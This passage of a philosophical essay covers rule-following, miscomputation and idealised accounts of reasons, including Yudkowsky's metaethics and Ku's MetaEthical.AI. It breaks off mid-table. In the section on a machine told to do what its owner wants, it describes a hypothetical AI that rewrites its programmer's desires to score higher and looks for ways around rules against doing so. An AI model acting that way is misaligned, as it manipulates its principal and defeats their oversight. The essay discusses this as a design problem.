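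If she decides that the device computes whichever function it gets right most often, then no device could have a consistent fault, because every reliable device always gets right the function that pairs each input with the output it actually produces. But a shopkeeper who bought the device for his till would still consider it faulty if it consistently gave him wrong totals.

The designer's intention distinguishes the shopkeeper's complaint from the cipher clerk's, but it can't settle what counts as an error for Vera. The designer is a person too, and the sceptic will ask what makes it true that she intended addition and not quus. A machine's standard of error comes from people, so appealing to machines can't explain where people's own standard comes from.

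### Ideal conditions and the threat of a circle

Philosophers who explain meaning by dispositions usually reply that the relevant dispositions are those a person has under ideal conditions. On this view, Vera means addition if she would give the sum when nothing interferes. The man who forgets to carry would also give the sum under ideal conditions, so he can mean addition too.

The account is circular if the ideal conditions are defined as ones in which Vera makes no mistakes, because we have to know what she means before we can tell which conditions those are. If we assume she means addition, then 5 is a mistake, the error-free conditions are ones in which she says 125, and the test confirms that she means addition. If we assume she means quus, then 125 is the mistake, the conditions have to exclude whatever makes her say it, and the test confirms that she means quus. In Wright's terms,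 conditions of this kind amount to "whatever it takes" to get the answer right.

We could describe the conditions differently, for example by requiring that Vera is sober, has slept for eight hours and has a pencil and plenty of paper. That avoids the circle, but a rested person with a pencil may still forget to carry, and nobody, however rested, can add numbers too long to write down. A longer list of conditions would remove more mistakes, but if we choose each condition because it makes people give the sum, we are relying on our own knowledge that they mean addition.

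Some philosophers of computing think the circle is avoidable. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, takes Kripke to be saying that we cannot maintain, without circularity, that a physical system realises any particular function with infinitely many inputs, and argues that the standard account of computing can meet this criticism. Even if he is right, the shopkeeper's complaint is about which function the machine *ought* to compute, and an account of which function it does compute does not by itself settle that.

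### How far reasons are like sums

Accounts that define reasons by an idealised procedure face the same choice. We could define the ideal conditions as those in which people respond correctly to their reasons, but that would leave the accounts empty. If we instead describe the conditions in neutral words, we have to ask whether they exclude all mistakes and only mistakes.

But reasons differ from sums. The sceptic does not question arithmetic. If Vera means addition, the value of 68 + 57 is settled, whatever she answers. Constructivists about reasons have no equivalent of arithmetic to settle the correct answer, so in this respect they are worse off than someone who merely can't say what Vera means.

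In another respect they are better off. "True belief about what is in the bottle" describes a condition without mentioning reasons, and it is enough to expose the mistake of the man who takes petrol for gin. But the circle still threatens the rest of the procedure. Suppose someone has always taken the necessary means to her ends, but has never had an end that required more than a year's effort. A sceptic could say she has been following a rule that requires the means only when they take a year or less. If so, she makes no mistake by her own standards when she wants to be a doctor, sees that this requires six years of study, and sees nothing in favour of studying. Street would answer, as she did about the traveller to Rome, that nobody can hold this combination of attitudes in full awareness. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what having an end involves, and we could not infer it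 from the woman's past behaviour.

Realists also have to be careful with Kripke's argument. If nothing makes it true that Vera means addition, then nothing makes it true that anyone means *reason* by "reason", and a realist's independent facts about reasons would be no use to people who could not refer to them. Since scepticism about meaning is a problem for everyone, the constructivist may fairly ask why she should have to answer it first.

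### Pettit's reply

Kripke's own proposal, on behalf of Wittgenstein, was to stop looking for a fact about Vera. Other people are entitled to say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough. Philip Pettit thinks that the way people deal with disagreement gives them more than this. He set out his view in *The Reality of Rule-Following* (1990) and developed it in *A Theory of Normal and Ideal Conditions* (1999). In outline:

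1. A few worked sums fit countless functions, but they leave a learner inclined to carry on in one way rather than another. For her, they are examples of the rule that this inclination picks out.
2. The inclination can't be the whole story, since whatever she felt inclined to say would then be right.
3. People notice that they respond differently from each other, and from themselves at other times. They assume that the conflicting responses cannot all stand.
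4. They look for a factor that explains the difference. It may be a disturbing factor, such as drink or coloured light, or a limiting one, such as colour-blindness or a lack of evidence. They discount the response that it affected.
5. Ideal conditions are those that this practice would leave standing, because they contain nothing that would lead people to discount a response. The right answer is the one people would give in those conditions.

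Suppose Vera and her colleague Tom add up the same receipts. She gets 125 and he gets 115. They recheck the columns and find that Tom did not carry the 1. He was up all night with a baby and has been contradicting his own earlier totals all morning. Tom withdraws his answer. Neither of them needed a definition of ideal conditions to do this, and they could see that their totals differed before they knew which was right. Pettit hopes to avoid the circle by starting his description of the practice from disagreement, which people can observe, and defining error by what they do about it.

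On Pettit's account, a majority can be wrong. If nine exhausted bookkeepers get 115 and one rested bookkeeper gets 125, people may well discount the nine, because tired people also disagree with themselves more often than rested people do. Even a whole community can be wrong at present, if further comparison would reveal a factor that nobody has noticed.

Pettit's account has more trouble with errors that would never produce a disagreement. If everyone failed to carry in the same sums and always would, nothing in their practice would correct the answer 115 for 68 + 57. Pettit could include other possible people, who would answer differently. But some possible people use quus. Vera and a quus-user would disagree about 68 + 57 however sober and well rested they were, and if their disagreement counted, no answer would be correct. The sensible reply is that they would eventually conclude that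 they were following different rules. This isn't a problem in arithmetic, because two people who mean different functions by "+" can both be right.

Deciding what counts as an error is a more serious problem in the case of reasons. Caligula and his victims respond very differently to pain, though he isn't drunk, tired or misinformed. His victims might say that his lack of compassion is a limiting factor, like colour-blindness, while he might say that their compassion is a disturbing one, like drink. If they conclude that they are following different rules, then Caligula means something else by "reason" and has made no mistake. A colour-blind man can check that other people, tested separately, all sort the same socks into the same two piles, which gives him good grounds to think he is missing something. The fact that other people all feel pity gives Caligula no similar grounds, because he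 already knows it and does not think it shows him anything about what to do.

Nadia, the accountant who is thinking of becoming a teacher, has a milder version of the problem. Her wishes after one order of experiences conflict with her wishes after the other, so she looks for a disturbing factor. It could be grief after the funeral or the novelty of a week among cheerful children. She can reach a consistent view by discounting either, and the practice doesn't determine which one she should discount.

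People can also misuse the practice. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright classified enslaved people's desire to run away as a mental illness. He had found a disagreement between them and their owners, named a disturbing factor and discounted the response it was supposed to affect. Pettit can say that this diagnosis would not have survived an honest search, since people who had never been enslaved wanted to be free just as much. That seems right, but the reply depends partly on the word "honest", which describes how people ought to carry out the practice. A persistent sceptic would add that the practice is a rule like any other, and would ask what makes it true that people have been discounting tired responses, and not responses that were tired *until now*.

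So Pettit's account identifies errors without an independent standard when people are trying to answer the same question and already largely agree on what counts as interference. Tom, for example, accepts that he went wrong and can say how. But if people disagree about what counts as interference, as in Caligula's case, the practice can produce agreement only if one side gives way, and giving way is not evidence that it was wrong.

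### How philosophers of computing define miscomputation

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini holds that any theory of physical computing must explain how a machine can compute something wrongly. A reader of his blog post *The Importance of Miscomputation* asked how this problem differed from Kripke's. Piccinini answered that Kripke was concerned with people who follow rules, whereas miscomputation concerns brains and artificial computers. He added that many philosophers regard the two as radically different, but that he saw a connection worth exploring.

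The usual approach judges an output against a specification. In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) classify errors by the stage of design or construction at which they arise, and hold that malfunctions are only one type. Suppose a customer wanted the two-digit device to show full sums. The architect may have misunderstood the request, the engineer may have turned a good plan into a bad procedure, the programmer may have mistyped a line, or a wire may have come loose. On this approach, displaying 25 is an error in each case because it doesn't match what the customer asked for, although the device is broken only in the last.

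Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues that none of these is an error in computing. If the architect, engineer or programmer made a mistake, the fault is that person's, and the machine did what it was built or told to do. More surprisingly, he argues that the loose wire doesn't make the machine miscompute either. Take a component that receives two inputs of either 0 or 5 volts and switches on if they add up to more than 7. It computes AND, because it switches on only when both inputs are 5. If wear lowers the threshold to 3, a single input of 5 is enough, and the component now computes OR. Dewhurst accepts that it has malfunctioned. But he thinks the only rule a component follows is the one embodied in its physical structure, and it follows its new rule as well as it followed the old one. If damage stops it from producing any output, it isn't computing at all,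 so it isn't miscomputing.

Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, agrees that physical structure alone determines what a machine computes, but holds that something outside the machine determines what it should compute, such as the designer's intention, its evolutionary history or its role in a larger system. A machine miscomputes when it computes one function but should have computed another. The worn component computes OR but should compute AND. Tucker mentions in a note that the same device could miscompute relative to one person's intention and not another's. The shopkeeper and the designer who wanted addition modulo 100 are in this position.

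Dewhurst grants that mismatches of Tucker's kind explain what people usually call miscomputation, and only wants to reserve the word "compute" for what the machine actually does, so their dispute is mostly about how to use that word. Both accept that a complete description of the machine's physical structure doesn't mention any errors, as Kripke said of his adding machine.

A theory could avoid this by letting the machine's proper function, what it is supposed to do, help determine what it computes. Tucker objects to one version, which Piccinini had suggested to him. Suppose that machines of a certain type should treat anything up to 3 volts as a 0 and anything above 5 as a 1, and should output 0 when they receive two 1s. A broken machine of this type can't distinguish 6 volts from 3. Given two inputs of 6 volts, it outputs 3 volts. If we classify the voltages as working machines do, it received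 two 1s and correctly output 0. Yet it treated both inputs as 0s because of its defect, the inability to tell the two voltages apart. Tucker would say it computed 0 from two 0s. His own view has a drawback, since it may imply that solar systems compute. He sketches an alternative on which a thing computes only if it has the function of computing, while its structure determines which function it computes.

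In *The Challenge of Miscomputation*, Fresco and Shagrir (2026) pose a dilemma for every account that explains computing by a norm. If the norm for the two-digit device is to add, the device violates it by showing 25, so it isn't computing. If the norm is only to compute something or other, the device complies by showing 25, so it isn't miscomputing. Tucker seems to escape the dilemma because his main account doesn't require a machine to comply with any norm in order to compute. An account that does require compliance has no obvious way to allow for a machine that computes badly.

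Constructivists who appeal to constitutive norms face a similar dilemma, because someone who breaks such a norm seems not to be valuing at all. Street replies that people who break the norm without noticing still count as valuing, as with the traveller who has never looked at a map. Fix's *The Error Condition* starts from the same requirement, that there can be no normative principles for action unless agents can go wrong. Fix argues that existing interpretations of this requirement implicitly treat error as a perfection of an action, and instead explains error as an imperfect exercise of the agent's capacities.

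### Errors in an agent that nobody designed

Unless a god made her, Vera has no designer, so definitions of error that depend on a designer's intention do not apply to her. Even if a god did make her, one could ask why she should care what the god intended. *Kripke on functionalism* (2016) explains a 1984 lecture in which Kripke discussed functionalism, the view that mental states are states of something like a program. Brains have no programmer, so if a brain runs a program and can also malfunction, something other than a programmer's intention must determine which of its outputs belong to the program and which are malfunctions.

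In some cases, evolution can determine a thing's function as a designer would. A heart that stops pumping has failed at what hearts evolved to do, and Tucker would say the same of a damaged part of the brain. But a history of selection can fail to settle the function, much as Vera's past sums do. Philosophers of biology often discuss a frog that snaps at any small dark thing that moves. Almost all such things in its ancestors' ponds were flies, so the ancestors would have survived equally well whether their visual system had the function of detecting flies or of detecting small dark moving things. The frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a lead pellet if the function is to detect flies, but not if it is to detect any small dark moving thing.

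Evolved functions also seem to be the wrong standard for reasons. A man with a strong taste for sugar may have a sense of taste that works perfectly well, and his doctor may still be right that he has reason to leave the cake. Dewhurst reports an example from Justin Garson that separates function from error in another way. A child who grows up in an abusive home becomes aggressive, which protects him there. He later moves to a safe home, where the same behaviour gets him into trouble and leads to a diagnosis of conduct disorder. On Garson's view, nothing in the child need be malfunctioning, because he learned well in a home unlike his current one.

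Dewhurst's own definition is that a thing follows whatever rule its structure embodies. This applies to people as easily as to machines, but it implies that people never make errors. By this definition, the man who forgets to carry and the drinker with the petrol are both following their present rules perfectly. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, goes further and holds that which computation a system performs is ascribed by an observer and is not a property of the system. If that were true of people, whether Vera had made a mistake would depend on the observer. Coelho Mollo, in *Against computational perspectivalism*, opposes views of this kind because cognitive scientists want to explain behaviour by what brains compute, which requires an objective account of that computation.

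The remaining possible source of the standard is the people who use a thing. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, describe Tatsuo Horiuchi, a retired Japanese man who painted landscapes with Excel's drawing tools. No specification had covered this use, but they don't count it as an error, and Excel's makers later improved the tools. On their view, correct behaviour is whatever the demands of designers, programmers, owners and users converge on, and a use becomes an error only if the specification explicitly forbids it.

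Buda and colleagues developed this view partly for machine-learning systems, which are more like Vera than a calculator is. People build the training process, but the finished model's function emerges from its training examples, and nobody specified it beforehand. Several models can do equally well on the same test data and still contradict each other about a new case, much as plus and quus agree for numbers below 57. Buda and colleagues therefore assess the model together with its training data and training process, and look to its users for the rest of the standard.

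Vera has no users in this sense, because she isn't for anything. The nearest equivalent is what she demands of herself. She wants totals that match the money in the till, so 115 is a mistake by her own standard, and she would agree if someone pointed it out. This definition could apply to an agent that nobody designed. But it relies on her wanting correct totals, so there must be a fact about what she wants that goes beyond how she has behaved so far. Also, someone like Caligula, who does everything he demands of himself, makes no mistakes by this definition.

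## Two calculators that disagree: morality as an idealised computation

Vera's wrong total is a mistake because she wants the right one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, proposes something similar for morality. He thinks a moral judgement is correct if it answers a question the speaker's brain embodies, and that people can get the answer wrong just as they can get a multiplication wrong. He explains the idea in two blog posts from 2008, *Morality as Fixed Computation* (8 August) and *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* (12 August).

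Yudkowsky first called morality a computation. He switched to "abstracted idealized dynamic" because he suspected the word "computation" made readers think of Microsoft Word. The new term refers to a process defined by its rules, regardless of what carries it out or whether anything ever does.

### What morality has in common with multiplication

Suppose someone shows you a rectangle of pebbles, with 19 along one side and 103 along the other. You don't know at once how many there are, but you can work out later, without looking at them again, that there are 1957. Yudkowsky thinks moral reasoning often works the same way. A person watches someone whip a slave, and it doesn't immediately occur to him that slavery is wrong. Later, without any new information, he imagines himself in the slave's place and concludes that it is.

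A very short set of rules can have results that nobody would guess. Yudkowsky mentions a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) with only six states and two symbols. He could describe it aloud in ten seconds, but it would write more than 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it stopped. Similarly, a person might know how she reasons about morality without knowing what conclusions that reasoning leads to.

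Yudkowsky also thinks that people who consider a moral question separately reach the same conclusion more often than they would by chance. Similarly, we can predict without looking at either display that two calculators with the same circuit diagram will show the same number. He claims only that such agreement between people would be unlikely unless they were asking similar questions, not that the similarity to calculators proves morality is a kind of arithmetic.

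What someone should do also depends on the facts. If cutting the green wire will disarm a bomb, the green wire is the one to cut, even if nobody knows this and nothing about the wire shows it. On Yudkowsky's view, there is a rule that takes the state of the world as input and gives "cut the green wire" as output. The rule has this output whether or not anyone applies it, just as 19 × 103 is 1957 even if nobody does the multiplication. This removes one difficulty about imagined procedures, which is that some have no definite result unless they are carried out. For example, if nobody tosses a coin, there is no fact about how it would have landed.

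### Why 1959 is wrong

Suppose one calculator gives 1957 for 19 × 103, and another gives 1959 because a cosmic ray has hit one of its transistors. Both obey the laws of physics. Electrons and quarks never make errors, so it is puzzling how a collection of them could make one.

Yudkowsky answers that the second calculator is wrong because it stopped doing what its user took it to be doing, which was multiplying 19 by 103. After the cosmic ray hit, the number it showed was the answer to some other question. The calculator is therefore wrong relative to its user's question, whereas Kripke's adding machine malfunctioned relative to its designer's program.

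Yudkowsky argues that 1959 is wrong, not just different, because anyone who relies on it will make false predictions about other calculators and about how many pebbles there are in 103 rows of 19. He also argues that no particular calculator can be the standard. If each of a hundred calculators is wrong one time in ten, any one of them may be wrong this time, and so may a person doing the sum in her head. He therefore compares them all with an idealised answer that is not defined as the output of any of them.

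This is a good account of how calculators go wrong, but Yudkowsky describes the standard in two ways that can conflict. He says that the faulty calculator departed from the user's *model* of it, and also that it departed from the *question* the user had in mind. Suppose a manufacturer fits a chip that adds ten to every product. An engineer who has studied the chip will correctly predict that the calculator will show 1967 for 19 × 103. The calculator matches her model, but its answer is still wrong, so the standard has to be the question.

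The people who use a calculator supply the question it is meant to answer. One reader of the post pointed out that people design calculators to answer their mathematical questions, but natural selection "designed" people only to make more copies of genes. Yudkowsky therefore needs another source for the question that a person's moral judgements are supposed to answer.

### What a majority can show

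To decide between the two calculators, Yudkowsky imagines consulting nine more, all of which show 1957, so ten now show 1957 and one shows 1959. Suppose that each calculator is wrong one time in ten, independently of the others, and that 1957 and 1959 were initially equally likely to be right. The odds in favour of 1957 are at least 9⁹ to 1, or about 387 million to one.

Even three calculators are much better than one. The chance that exactly two err is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, and the chance that all three err is 0.001, so two or more err only 2.8 per cent of the time. If a calculator that errs is equally likely to show any of 100 wrong numbers, two or more will show the same wrong number only about 3 times in 10,000.

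These figures depend on the errors being independent. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that every calculator of a certain model has the chip that adds ten. Three otherwise normal calculators of that model will all show 1967 if the chip is faulty and 1957 if it is sound. They agree in either case, so for someone who can't check the product another way, their agreement leaves the chance of a faulty chip at 5 per cent, however many calculators of that model are used.

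One reader raised the possibility that everyone's moral judgement might contain the equivalent of a calculator's faulty chip. If nine calculators in ten gave 1967 for 19 × 103, the reader could find the error by laying out pebbles and counting them. When the question is moral, the reader can examine only their own judgement and other people's.

Yudkowsky's explanation of agreement strengthens this objection. We can predict that two calculators with the same circuit diagram will agree, but we can predict it just as confidently if the diagram is faulty. Agreement among calculators that multiply in different ways would be better evidence that their answer is correct, and Yudkowsky does mention a hundred such calculators. But people inherit similar brains and often have similar upbringings, so they are more like calculators of the same model.

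He could reply that in the moral case no fault could be common to everyone. If the moral question just is the one that human brains embody, then whatever all those brains do when working properly is part of the question. This answers the reader's worry, but it means that if Bob's neighbours all disagree with him, their disagreement may be evidence that he has answered their shared question wrongly, but not that the question is the right one to ask.

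### A machine told to do what its owner wants

If human brains determine the moral question, it might seem that whatever people want is right. Yudkowsky calls the computation fixed in order to rule this out. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* he imagines a programmer who builds a powerful AI and tries to give it the principle "Do what I want". The programmer has a weak desire for X, which is hard to obtain. The AI assigns these values to four possible situations:

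| | 20 of X exist | 30 of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer weakly desires X | +20 | 0 |
| Programmer strongly desires Y | 0 | +60 |

The AI can score 20 by supplying X, but it can score 60 by making the programmer want Y and then supplying Y. Yudkowsky suggests that Y might be iron atoms, which are very stable. The AI would then make the programmer long for iron, and it would destroy the world by producing as much iron as possible.

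He doesn't think the design can be repaired. Suppose the AI scores 1 if the programmer gets what he wants, however strongly he wants it, and 0 if he doesn't. If it has a 90 per cent chance of producing X and a 99.99 per cent chance of producing iron, it still scores higher on average by making him want iron. A rule against changing the programmer would also prevent the AI from talking to him, since conversation changes people. And if the rule banned only certain ways of changing him, the AI would have a motive to find others.

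Yudkowsky compares the design to an odd kind of calculator. When someone presses 2 + 3, an ordinary calculator, which he calls Type 1, computes what 2 + 3 is. A Type 2 calculator computes what *it* will display when someone presses those keys. If it displays 17, 17 is the correct answer to the question it was computing. Nothing it displays could be an error, just as Enoch's watch can't be wrong because its reading determines the time.

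Yudkowsky says people are like the Type 1 calculator. We don't look forward to a future in which someone has altered us to love iron and given us plenty of it. Elsewhere in the series, he says that if someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, it still would not be right to kill them. The word "right", as he uses it now, refers to a particular question, and the pill would not change its answer.

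But he does not regard people's present values as final. Moral arguments can change what a person wants for its own sake, and even what she counts as a moral argument. The framework is fixed only in the sense that all these changes develop from one starting point. So he has to distinguish changes that belong to the computation, such as those produced by a good argument, from changes that interfere with it, such as those produced by the pill. Calling the computation fixed still leaves him with the problem of separating insight from brainwashing.

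### Toby Ord's request for an exact statement

Yudkowsky wrote *Morality as Fixed Computation* in reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had summarised Yudkowsky's view as the claim that "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. Ord took being fully informed to include access to the best philosophical arguments as well as the relevant facts. Ord's summary would have made Yudkowsky's view a fairly ordinary idealised-procedure account.

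Yudkowsky rejected the summary. On his view, to say that one should do something is to say that it answers a particular question. The question starts with how to keep one's people safe and how everyone could have more fun, and includes many other concerns that he can't list. Someone who took the pill and then learned every fact might attempt something that doesn't answer that question. In terms of the Euthyphro contrast, what a fully informed person would do can indicate what is right, as litmus indicates acid, but doesn't make it right. Still, Yudkowsky is not a realist of the usual kind, because he doesn't think the question has authority apart from the minds that ask it.

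Under the second post, Ord wrote that he could not tell whether he agreed with the view, because Yudkowsky had not stated it precisely enough. He asked for a single "if and only if" sentence linking a person's judgement about what someone should do to natural facts, with a paragraph or two to remove ambiguities. Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't sure what Ord wanted, and that he found mainstream philosophy too vague for work on AI. He complained that philosophers who write about causal decision theory use a probability function without ever saying how to compute it. Ord replied that he was asking for clear English, not symbols. As a model, he offered a view that neither of them held:

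When X judges that Y should Z, X is judging that, if she were fully informed, she would want Y to Z.

Ord pointed out that this allows X to be mistaken and gives other people a way to persuade her. Its drawback is that X might correctly judge that Y should do something while someone else correctly judges that Y should not.

Another reader then tried to write the statement for Yudkowsky. In this version, X judges that Z is the solution to a problem implicitly defined by the mental machinery that X and Y both use to judge what is desirable. Someone, apparently Ord, replied with a series of questions. If Y is a psychopath who will never accept that he shouldn't kill, X can surely still judge that he shouldn't, even though she knows they don't share this machinery. The questioner also asked whether the problem was the one X has in mind now or the one she would arrive at after a great deal of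 thought.

The hardest question was what it means to "solve" a problem that is a list of questions. Suppose one action scores 3 for fun and −1 for people's control over their own lives, while another scores 1 for fun and 2 for control. With equal weights the totals are 2 and 3, so the second action is better. If fun counts double, they are 5 and 4, and the first is better. The list has no answer until something determines the weights. Yudkowsky would presumably say that the weights are somewhere in the brain, where nobody can read them.

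Another reader proposed a sharper test. Each person's brain runs a program for evaluating actions, and an evaluation is moral if it would stay the same whatever program the person performing the action had. This fits the pill example, since changing what the killer wants does not change our verdict on the killing. But the reader thought the test made morality a special kind of personal preference, and doubted that morality needed a separate part of the program. Similarly, a program that lists the whole numbers by repeatedly adding 1 produces every prime, though no part of it is specifically for producing primes.

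### Which computation a brain performs

Between these two posts, Yudkowsky published *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, a reply to the philosopher Richard Chappell. Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't. Chappell objected that on Yudkowsky's account, Bob's claim is true if his own moral norms prohibit abortion, and Sally can accept that they do. The account therefore seems to leave them nothing to disagree about.

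Yudkowsky replied that Bob can be wrong about what his own morality implies. He may have false beliefs about what foetuses are aware of, or have formed his idea of a person while confused about consciousness. His Christian upbringing may also affect how he weighs the considerations, even though he now regards that influence as illegitimate. If Bob and Sally are asking the same question, at least one of them has answered it wrongly. Otherwise, they are asking different questions and only think they disagree. Yudkowsky advises against concluding that other human beings are asking a different question, and reserves that conclusion for cases like a machine that cares only about making paperclips.

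Chappell accepted that people can be wrong about their own moral commitments, but he asked what determines which computation a person is referring to. One answer was the computation her brain performs when she tries to work out what she should do. Chappell thought this raised the same question again, because the physical facts about a brain fit many computations, depending on how one abstracts and idealises. This is a case of underdetermination, in which the available facts don't settle which of several rival descriptions is correct.

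For example, suppose Bob helps strangers who share his accent and ignores the rest. His brain might be computing how to help anyone in need, with a prejudice interfering, or it might be correctly computing how to help people like himself. Both descriptions fit all his behaviour and the neural activity behind it, but only the first implies that he makes mistakes.

Yudkowsky's remark about Bob's upbringing suggests a way to choose. If Bob himself regards the influence of accents as illegitimate, that favours the first description. This is plausible for people who have fairly clear views about what should influence them. But those views also come from the brain, and some of them may themselves be faulty. In a discussion under *[SEQ RERUN] Morality as Fixed Computation*, a later reposting of the first essay, one reader imagined a woman called Mary who is perfectly content with her selfish desires,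 except that a bug in her brain makes her sensitive to moral arguments. One could say that the arguments show Mary what she should do, or that they exploit a fault in her.

Another reader replied to Chappell that physical facts always leave open which computation the universe is performing, yet engineers can still build bridges that stand, because they need only a model that is close enough. This is reasonable if the rival descriptions of someone's brain imply that they should act in nearly the same way. Bob's case is different because the two descriptions imply opposite conclusions about the strangers he ignores.

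Philosophers of computing have faced a more extreme version of Chappell's problem. *Computation in Context* (2024) discusses an argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that every physical system performs every computation. It replies that once context supplies a particular way of regarding a system, the claim that the system performs a given computation is far from trivial. A calculator's users supply such a context. *Towards a Unified Theory of Implementation* (Wiggershaus 2023) similarly connects the correctness of computational artefacts with the functions people ascribe to them. But this doesn't help with Bob, since Chappell was asking what makes one way of regarding Bob's brain better than another.

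### Correction and stubbornness

A reader called jsalvati suggested a practical test. If Bob is miscalculating, someone can show him his mistake and he will then calculate correctly. If his computation really differs from Sally's, no argument will make them agree, and they will become enemies.

Chappell had two objections. The first was path dependence. There may be several ways to correct Bob, each leading him to a different conclusion that no later argument could change. In that case, nothing makes one of these conclusions the true output of his original morality. Chappell suspected that this was very common, in which case there might be no facts about what anyone's morality is.

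His second objection was that the test makes it impossible to be stubbornly wrong. Suppose Bob holds inconsistent moral beliefs and no argument affects him. By jsalvati's test, the contradictions are part of his true morality, and he is computing it perfectly. Under *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Chappell had already described a Bob whose illogical view only brain surgery could change. Chappell wanted to say that this Bob is mistaken, and doubted that Yudkowsky could say so.

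These objections are decisive against jsalvati's test, but Yudkowsky had not proposed it. He rejected Ord's summary because he did not want to define rightness by what a person would end up doing, and he has the same reason not to define it by what Bob would end up believing. He can say that Bob's question has a definite answer even if no argument would lead Bob to it, just as a broken calculator is wrong about 19 × 103 even if nobody can repair it.

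But if Bob's possible responses to argument don't determine his question, something else must. Chappell asked which empirical facts define Bob's morality, and the two posts do not specify them. Yudkowsky says nobody can print out the question because it is too complicated and people have no access to their own workings. That would explain why we can't state the question, but it doesn't show that there is a single question to state.

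### Caligula and the word "right"

The comparison with calculators shows that a person can be wrong about what her own standards imply, and that this requires no facts beyond those of arithmetic and natural science. But it assumes that her brain computes an answer to one definite question, and that other people's brains mostly do the same for that question. Calling morality a computation doesn't support either assumption. One reader remarked that if everything minds do is computation, morality is trivially a computation too.

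In a reply to Yudkowsky, the blog Rationally Speaking (2013) agrees that moral reasoning is a kind of applied logic, but says that it is not logic "all the way down", because contingent facts about human nature supply the axioms. Creatures with different needs could reason from other axioms without making a logical mistake.

Caligula seems to be such a creature. If the question guiding his choices is how to make people suffer as much as possible, he answers it very well. One reader of *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* worried that he would be just as convinced of any other consistent moral system if he happened to hold it. Yudkowsky answered that the reader would then correctly believe the new system to be "frooter" than the others, which is not the same as better.

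Yudkowsky can therefore say that Caligula should not torture anyone, because "should" refers to our question, whoever is acting, and torture is a very bad answer to it. Street can't say this, since she ties Caligula's reasons to his own judgements. But Caligula can agree with Yudkowsky that torture is not right and carry on torturing people because it is frooter, just as we can accept that kindness is not frooter and carry on being kind. Chappell holds that moral standards are common to all fully reasonable agents, so if Caligula rejects them, he is less than fully reasonable, however well he answers his own question.

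## MetaEthical.AI: reading an agent's reasons off a model of the brain

Chappell had asked which facts about Bob's brain determine what Bob's morality is, and June Ku has tried to give an answer exact enough to program. Ku, whose background is in academic philosophy and programming, introduced her proposal in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) and put the code on MetaEthical.AI. She wanted to define a goal that would be safe to give to an AI far more intelligent than people, so she had to write out an idealised-procedure account in much more detail than philosophers usually give.

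She assumes that the computer has unlimited time and memory, and that it is given a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it, which shows how each brain would respond to every possible input. These are large assumptions, but they let her ask what a person's values *are* without also asking how anyone could find them out. She summarizes the project as "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is a theoretical design for an ideally intelligent agent that also requires unlimited computation, and "Friendly" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI that is good for people.

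### From brain states to beliefs and desires

A causal model of a brain describes cells and signals, not beliefs or desires, so the computer first searches for a decision algorithm that redescribes the brain in terms of degrees of belief, preferences and decisions. Ku lists the requirements in an outline from later in 2019, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*.

The algorithm must match the brain's causal structure. Applying the algorithm to a translated brain state must always give the same result as letting the brain run for a moment and translating its new state. Suppose the computer translates one of Nadia's brain states as wanting tea and believing that there is some in the kitchen. If the algorithm then yields a decision to go to the kitchen, her brain must move into a state that translates as that decision.

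The physical facts about a brain fit many descriptions, so several algorithms might pass this test. Ku adds criteria for choosing between them. The algorithm should compress the brain's behaviour, giving a short description of how one state leads to the next. It should be charitable, making the person's beliefs fit together and her decisions serve her aims. It should also be ambitious, explaining as much of the brain's behaviour as possible.

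Compression gives Ku a partial answer to Kripke's sceptic. A program for quus normally needs everything in a program for addition, plus a clause about 57, so describing Vera as adding is shorter. But the program for addition would be longer in a programming language that had quus as a basic operation and lacked addition, so the answer depends on which language someone chooses.

Compression and charity can also hide mistakes. If we look only at the sums of the man who forgets to carry, he seems to be correctly performing addition without carrying. That description is shorter than "he adds but forgets to carry", and more charitable. Ku can reply that the computer also takes into account what the man would do if someone pointed to the column he got wrong. If he would groan and correct the total, an algorithm that explains the groan has to treat the first total as a mistake. The reply is good,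 but the verdict still depends on how much each requirement counts. The more weight we give to charity, the fewer mistakes we will find, and facts about the man's brain don't settle how much weight to give it.

### Criteria for deciding what to value

Most decisions are about what to do, but people also decide what to value and how to make decisions. Nadia does this if she asks whether to let a colleague's funeral affect how much she wants to teach. Ku calls the standards for such decisions higher-order criteria. The algorithm represents them with a higher-order utility function, which ranks ways of valuing and deciding, much as an ordinary utility function ranks outcomes.

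Ku takes no official position on what people's criteria are, but she suspects that they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit each other.

Ku defines a person's rational values as those the person's decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions, judged by the person's own higher-order criteria, and avoided unrelated distortions of value. If Joe has a criterion for resolving conflicts between his values, it determines whether he should give up cigarettes or care less about his health. Ku therefore doesn't need Street's general rule that the stronger value wins, but she does need Joe to have a criterion that resolves the conflict.

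Ku originally tried to extract these criteria from the brain and apply them directly. She later decided that brains are too messy for this, so the computer instead simulates every possible continuation of the person, meaning every way the person's life and thinking might go from now on. It then combines the continuations' final values. A continuation gets more weight if it satisfies the person's criteria well, if it is likely, and if it has what Ku calls agential identity with the original person.

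Agential identity is meant to prevent the result from describing a stranger, which was Rosati's worry about fully informed advisers. Ku equates it with a lack of distortion, so someone who changes her values a great deal by following her own criteria can still have a high degree of agential identity with her earlier self.

### Weighting the continuations

An invented example shows what agential identity contributes. Iris is deciding whether to leave her house to her nephew (X) or to a donkey sanctuary (Y). In the first continuation, she spends a quiet year thinking it over and chooses her nephew. In the second, she stays busy, hardly changes and chooses the sanctuary. In the third, she joins a commune whose daily exercises make her very good at applying her criteria. But life there also gives her a passion for animals unrelated to those criteria, and she chooses the sanctuary.

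Suppose that the three are equally likely, and that the computer multiplies each continuation's score on Iris's criteria by its similarity to her in Ku's sense:

| Continuation | Favours | Score on criteria | Similarity to Iris | Weight |
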